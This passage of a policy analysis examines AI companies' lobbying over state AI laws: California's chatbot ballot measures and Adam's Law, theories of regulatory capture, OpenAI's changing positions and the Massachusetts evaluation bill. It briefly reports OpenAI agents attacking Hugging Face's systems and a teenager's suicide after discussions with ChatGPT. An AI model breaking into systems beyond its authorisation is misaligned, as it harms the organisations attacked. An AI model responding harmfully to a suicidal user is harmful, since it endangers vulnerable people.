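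The privacy campaign and Workday's both involved the same legislator, Maroney. He sponsored Connecticut's privacy law, which The Record describes as industry-friendly and which many other states copied. He then convened legislators from several states to coordinate their AI bills, and a Workday executive presented the company's proposals to them in March 2024. Shavers made a public-interest case for coordination, saying that conflicting state rules would be hard for companies to follow. But the wish for uniformity does not explain why Workday's template lacked audits, since states could agree on a strict text as easily as a lenient one.

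### Rival ballot measures on children and chatbots

In California, a company and an advocacy group wrote competing rules and then merged them. The state already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law also creates a private right of action, which lets injured people sue.

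Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had wanted more and sponsored AB 1064, which would have kept children from using chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and technology trade groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all.

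Common Sense Media responded by proposing a ballot measure in October 2025. The measure would have made the state assess AI products and identify any that were "unacceptable" for children, ArcaMax reported. OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Each measure provided that if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect, so OpenAI's milder measure could have cancelled the stricter one.

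OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure on 9 January 2026, so voters never had to choose between their separate proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the joint measure's author. The measure required companies to estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits, banned advertising aimed at children, and was meant to prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance. These provisions did much more than repeat existing law, so OpenAI had moved a long way from its first proposal.

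But Common Sense Media's original measure would have let families sue, while the joint one left enforcement to the state Attorney General, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported. Common Sense Media gave up private lawsuits even though SB 243 already let injured people sue over violations of its own rules.

Other child-safety groups attacked both the text and how it was negotiated. Two of them told LAist that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability (*OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, objected to putting the rules in the state constitution. This was a serious defect because the field changes quickly and only another statewide vote can amend California's constitution.

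By April the sponsors had paused their campaign, and legislators were using the joint measure as the framework for two parallel bills, AB 2023 and Padilla's SB 1119. SB 1119 became Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The table tracks the main provisions using an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2023* (2026), and a summary of the final bill by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*.

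| Subject | Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | AB 2023, April 2026 | Adam's Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Constitutional amendment | Statute | Statute |
| Age checks | Required | Required, using an age signal from the user's device | As in April |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly, under the Attorney General's rules | Required, with findings sent to the Attorney General |
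| Lawsuits by families | None | For any violation that causes actual harm | Only for failures on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings or harmful outputs |
| Targeted advertising to children | Banned | Banned | Strictly limited in chats |

Legislators restored the right to sue, but in a narrower form than they had proposed in April. A family could sue if a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the operator had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A family apparently could not sue merely because the operator had skipped an audit. The compromise lets families seek compensation for the violations most likely to hurt a child and leaves the state to enforce the paperwork requirements.

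The duty to warn parents also became narrower. The April version would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 24 hours of signs that a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm, including discrimination and financial loss. The final law requires notice if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that the child has already self-harmed. Companies had reason to want this change, as did teenagers who don't want a chatbot to tell their parents about every problem.

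The provisions that Common Sense Media put into the joint measure mostly survived, but its original plan to have the state declare some products unacceptable did not. That loss is not good evidence of OpenAI's influence, because Newsom had already vetoed one bill for coming too close to a ban. OpenAI had few provisions of its own to lose, because its first measure added little to existing law.

Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It limits how long children can talk to chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In August, OpenAI (2026) had written to him that it "strongly supports" the bill, which it presented as building on its own work, including the joint measure. Not all of the industry shared OpenAI's position. A group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the April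 version and wanted amendments to its "overly prescriptive" duties.

OpenAI helped to negotiate the final text. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a source who described "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which clauses were in dispute. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", so it is unclear who narrowed the right to sue.

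The benefit to Anthropic is clearer. Forlini reports that the company negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), other operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A ban in a company's terms of use does not stop a 15-year-old from claiming to be an adult, so Anthropic's exemption is safe for children only if the company enforces its age limit.

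## What the differences reveal about incentives

Commercial interest easily explains why Anthropic negotiated an exemption from Adam's Law. It is harder to explain why Anthropic supports a stricter state bill than OpenAI does, or why OpenAI asked for voluntary federal rules in 2025 and mandatory ones in 2026. Several theories could explain these choices, and they make different predictions about each part of a rule.

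### Six explanations and their predictions

The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* applies this idea to large technology companies. To explain how this happens, it uses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of voters who each have a little.

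A single company can also use regulation against its competitors by supporting duties that cost them more than they cost the company itself, a strategy economists call *raising rivals' costs*. The burden can fall on customers too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the choice between regulating developers of large models and regulating the specialists who adapt them, and warns that putting every safety duty on the specialists might burden smaller firms.

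Companies may regulate themselves to make a law seem unnecessary. The AI Now Institute sees this pattern in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to voluntary testing with the government while much of the industry fought SB 1047. Companies may also gain influence because officials depend on them for facts, which is known as information capture.

Companies usually say their technical knowledge lets them see that a rule won't work. They may also distrust the officials who would enforce it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies could capture a central regulator, but so could educators, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose interests AI threatens. Anthropic has a particular reason for distrust because of its dispute with the Defense Department. A judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in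 that dispute in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

The predictions in the table are inferences from each theory, and its supporters have not necessarily made them about AI laws.

| Explanation | Coverage | Outside checks | Enforcement | Liability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation acquired by industry | Whatever protects existing companies | Lenient, or a barrier to newcomers | Weak against existing companies | Capped or excused | Overridden if stricter |
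| Raising rivals' costs | Broad enough to include rivals | Strict where the company already complies | Strong on the same points | Strict if rivals are less able to pay | Welcome if rivals find them harder |
| Self-regulation to forestall law | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary | At most, penalties for breaking one's own promises | Safe harbour for following a framework | Overridden |
| Information capture | Measures outsiders cannot check | Based on the company's evidence | Officials must prove their case with company data | Victims must prove fault | No clear prediction |
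| Technical knowledge | Measures that track danger | Workable tests and competent evaluators | Flexible on methods, firm on oversight | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Fear of arbitrary government | Fixed by statute | Private evaluators | Courts decide before officials act | Acceptable, since courts apply it | Could go either way |

Stigler's theory and the theory of raising rivals' costs can make opposite predictions about whether companies will favor strict rules. Suppose a law requires an evaluation costing $12 million a year. Company X already pays for something similar and would spend only $1 million more, while Company Y would pay the full amount and release its next model a month late. Together they would spend an extra $13 million, so a trade association representing both should oppose the law. But if Y's delay brought X an extra $5 million in profit, X would gain $4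 million overall and should support the law.

Stigler's theory can predict strict rules as well as weak ones. A licence that newcomers cannot afford may be worth more to established companies than it costs them. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it is hard to refute, so it helps to ask who would pay for a particular duty.

A company may also want strict rules for everyone because being careful alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark, 2020) described safe development under competition as a collective action problem that regulation has to solve. Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. A company can support the same bill for this reason or to raise its rivals' costs. The two motives lead to different behavior when the bill requires something the company does not yet do, because a company trying only to burden its rivals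 would avoid a rule that cost it as much as it cost them.

### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people from European and British policy organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

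Interviewees identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence through academia came up in 10 interviews, information management in 9, and the media and the status of technology executives and engineers in 7 each. Four experts thought donations and gifts were important.

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true of the leading developers. The other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

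A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, because they would avoid new spending while their competitors would have to meet the same standard. California's SB 53 fits this description because it made it a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, which some companies already did. But existing practice did not determine companies' positions on the bill, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks and only Anthropic supported it before it passed.

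Wei's interviews also help explain why Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Nine interviewees described companies controlling what officials could learn, for example by withholding details of their training data and publicising flattering uses of their products. Only one described companies overwhelming officials with material.

These counts do not measure how often companies use each channel or how well it works. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the list may have prompted some answers. The experts could describe companies' motives only from outside, and they disagreed. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first, while another suspected them of seeking political advantage over unpopular competitors.

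Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and interviews alone can't prove either the influence or the harm. Interviews are more useful for learning about private behaviour, which researchers can then check against drafts and emails.

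Researchers who define capture more broadly find more of it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms, among which it includes breaking or contesting existing privacy, copyright and labour laws. But a company can escape regulation by breaking a privacy law without influencing anyone who writes the rules.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

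*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies' technical work can protect them from regulation. The paper uses the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding the law and changing it. End-to-end encryption can help a company avoid the burdens of existing law, because a messaging service that cannot read its users' messages has little to give the police. Safety evaluations can help a company shape future law. A company that designs the tests and promises to act on the results becomes an authority on what counts as safe, so legislators may see less need for their own requirements.

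Amodei argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that evaluations were immature, which he called "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had described risk evaluation as "nascent" in 2023. Google told EU officials that privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to "provide direct access to datasets", which the draft AI Act required. Google's example is the most revealing because the technology that protected privacy would also have limited what regulators could inspect.

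Yew and Judge's claim is that the arguments are useful to companies, and a true argument can be just as useful as a false one. They do not argue that these technologies fail to protect people or that companies are insincere about them. Evaluations, for example, really were immature, as SaferAI's scores for even the best provisions in the industry's frameworks showed.

If a company opposes prescriptive rules because the science is immature, its proposals should leave room for such rules once the science improves. Anthropic had told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense later, but its federal draft bill left no room for them. This supports Yew and Judge's reading over the simpler explanation of technical caution, though the evidence is weaker if Amodei had not read the draft, as he said.

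Competition with China has served as a similar argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the case for giving up safety rules to win the race persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. This is plausible, but a convenient argument can still be correct. The paper's better evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, deregulation gives little lasting advantage. Supporters of the race could reply that a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry, so the figure does not settle the dispute either.

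### The Massachusetts split

Companies' reactions to a single bill are easier to compare than their general statements. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require leading AI developers to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the findings would be public but the state could not use them to halt development. The reviewers would judge a model's dangers for themselves, and a separate yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework and the law.

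Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Safety groups also supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the legislators in August asking them to copy the Illinois law instead.

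Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. A quick inspection is enough for a car because its design already has to meet safety standards, but no state has set comparable standards for frontier models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to their own frontier models, so their business models explain little of the split. New evidence of danger doesn't explain it either, because both companies had seen the attack on Hugging Face.

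A four-month cycle would fit Anthropic's existing practice, since the company already promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. A related text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, would have required developers to update a risk report every 180 days, which is also within Anthropic's range. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, so the Massachusetts rule would have made Anthropic do more than it does now, though perhaps with less extra work than its competitors.

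That difference could make the bill a way of raising rivals' costs, but there is little evidence of how large the difference is. OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Anthropic develops such models too, so it would face some of the same delay. The state could not block a model, so any delay would come from the time and access evaluators needed.

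Political exposure explains Anthropic's position better than it explains OpenAI's. Supporting the bill strengthens Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded laboratory. OpenAI had a greater need to repair its reputation after its agents attacked Hugging Face, yet it opposed the evaluations a month later.

The two companies also had different plans for state law. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last, while OpenAI wanted states to converge on one standard. Fowler said inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". Inconsistent laws do cause problems, but OpenAI was treating the Illinois law as the limit for other states when it was only weeks old.

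Anthropic's federal draft bill does not fit the ratchet well. It would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation, probably including the Massachusetts rule Anthropic had praised. Praising a state bill that may never pass commits Anthropic to little, whereas a federal law would bind it for years. Pending the revised draft Anthropic has promised, existing practice and reputation explain its behaviour in Massachusetts, while its federal text looks more like the ordinary industry preference that Stigler's theory predicts.

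Campaign donations are weaker evidence of incentives. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the donations came while legislators were considering the rule. Employees may share their company's interests, but they also have their own political views, and the sum does not show that anyone changed a vote.

The rule may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that in early December, the House version of the bill still lacked the rule and negotiators had not agreed on a final text. The bill dies unless both chambers pass the same version by 5 January 2027.

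### OpenAI's change of position

Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal framework that would displace state AI laws. Axios (2025) noted that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promising growth and victory over China. Political exposure explains this shift well, because the new administration wanted to hear about growth and nothing had made the technology less dangerous.

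When Congress did not pass preemption, OpenAI turned to the states. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a 2026 Politico article, described the state laws OpenAI favoured as generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted. Terms.Law reports that OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's bill, the RAISE Act, with California's. These reports make it more likely that lobbying helped make the RAISE Act milder, though they do not show which clauses OpenAI affected.

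OpenAI then accepted stricter rules in stages. It backed compulsory audits in Illinois, which "pleasantly surprised" Nathan Calvin of Encode, according to Politico. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. It also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning the earlier lobbying.

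Lehane wrote that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of the four bills in the past but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Some details support this explanation. OpenAI's June blueprint limited incident reports to deployed models. By September, Lehane wanted companies to notify the victim whenever a model broke into another organisation's protected systems, even during development or evaluation.

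This request would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, so it could reflect a lesson about safety or an effort to limit political damage. But the attack cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits two months earlier. By then the company had failed to get federal preemption, and Anthropic's Mythos had shown how good models were becoming at finding software vulnerabilities, so both could have contributed to the change.

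Of the four California bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119, the children's chatbot bill, puts substantial duties directly on the company, which had helped to negotiate it. As Lehane describes the others, SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 makes gene-synthesis companies follow screening standards. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence Newsom's decision but not the text.

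OpenAI was less accommodating about the Massachusetts evaluations, which would have imposed a new and recurring cost. Lehane wrote that the company supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts bill, which seems to mean the yearly compliance audit. He preferred a federal requirement for technical assessments, and there are good reasons to prefer one, including consistent standards and better protection for sensitive information. But until Congress passed such a requirement, OpenAI would not have to undergo the assessments.

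SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Lehane wanted federal rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, and opposed using safety rules to restrict open models. A company trying to burden weaker competitors would want the rules to reach them, which weakens the suggestion by an expert quoted in Fortune that strengthening SB 53 could also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

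OpenAI still benefits from how it describes the danger, because its description supports letting frontier laboratories keep building as well as regulating them. In The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Lehane warned of persistent AI attacks using open models, many of them Chinese, and said people would need "really superior models to fend them off".

New evidence and political circumstances best explain why OpenAI changed when it did, and compliance costs explain why the change was limited. Clark's collective action argument also fits the call for mandatory rules, since Lehane wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

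### What independent drafters gain

Independent drafters do not pay to comply with their own rules, so they have less reason to remove a duty that achieves little. Anthropic noticed SB 1047's needless price-list rules and its catch-22 on testing because it would have had to obey the bill. Because independent drafters don't bear compliance costs, they can also more easily set an early deadline for audits without checking whether enough auditors exist.

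Legislators want credit for passing laws. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, so a sponsor has a reason to start with a draft closer to what companies already do. Independent drafts can therefore come to resemble company drafts even if no company suggests a clause.

In Massachusetts, the sponsors put the evaluation rule in an economic development bill. Legislators who want the bill's other benefits may accept the rule, but negotiators can drop it without a separate vote. Ryan notes that Governor Maura Healey, who was then seeking re-election and trying to attract AI companies, had not included the rule in her own proposal.

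Advocacy groups and researchers have financial interests too, usually much smaller than the companies'. An alarming warning can attract donors, and an organisation that evaluates models gains clients if the law requires evaluations. These interests favour stricter rules and more outside testing. They are a reason to examine a claim that only specialist evaluators can judge a model, though they do not make the proposals wrong.

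Funding can also pull academics towards companies. Wei's interviewees said that industry pays for research centres and controls the computing power that academics need to study large models. A company can fund people who already agree with it, so it need not change anyone's opinion. One AI ethics researcher described asking a small circle of colleagues, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and said that a large share had.

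*Law Proofing the Future* is more suspicious of legislators. It argues that new technologies produce a cycle of wonder, fear and hasty law, which it traces back to the printing press. This history is a useful warning, but it does not show whether a particular fear is justified, and AI agents had already broken into another company's systems by the time Massachusetts legislators voted.

SB 53 and the frontier laws modelled on it do not make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. They probably would if their independent drafters were influenced mainly by not having to pay compliance costs.
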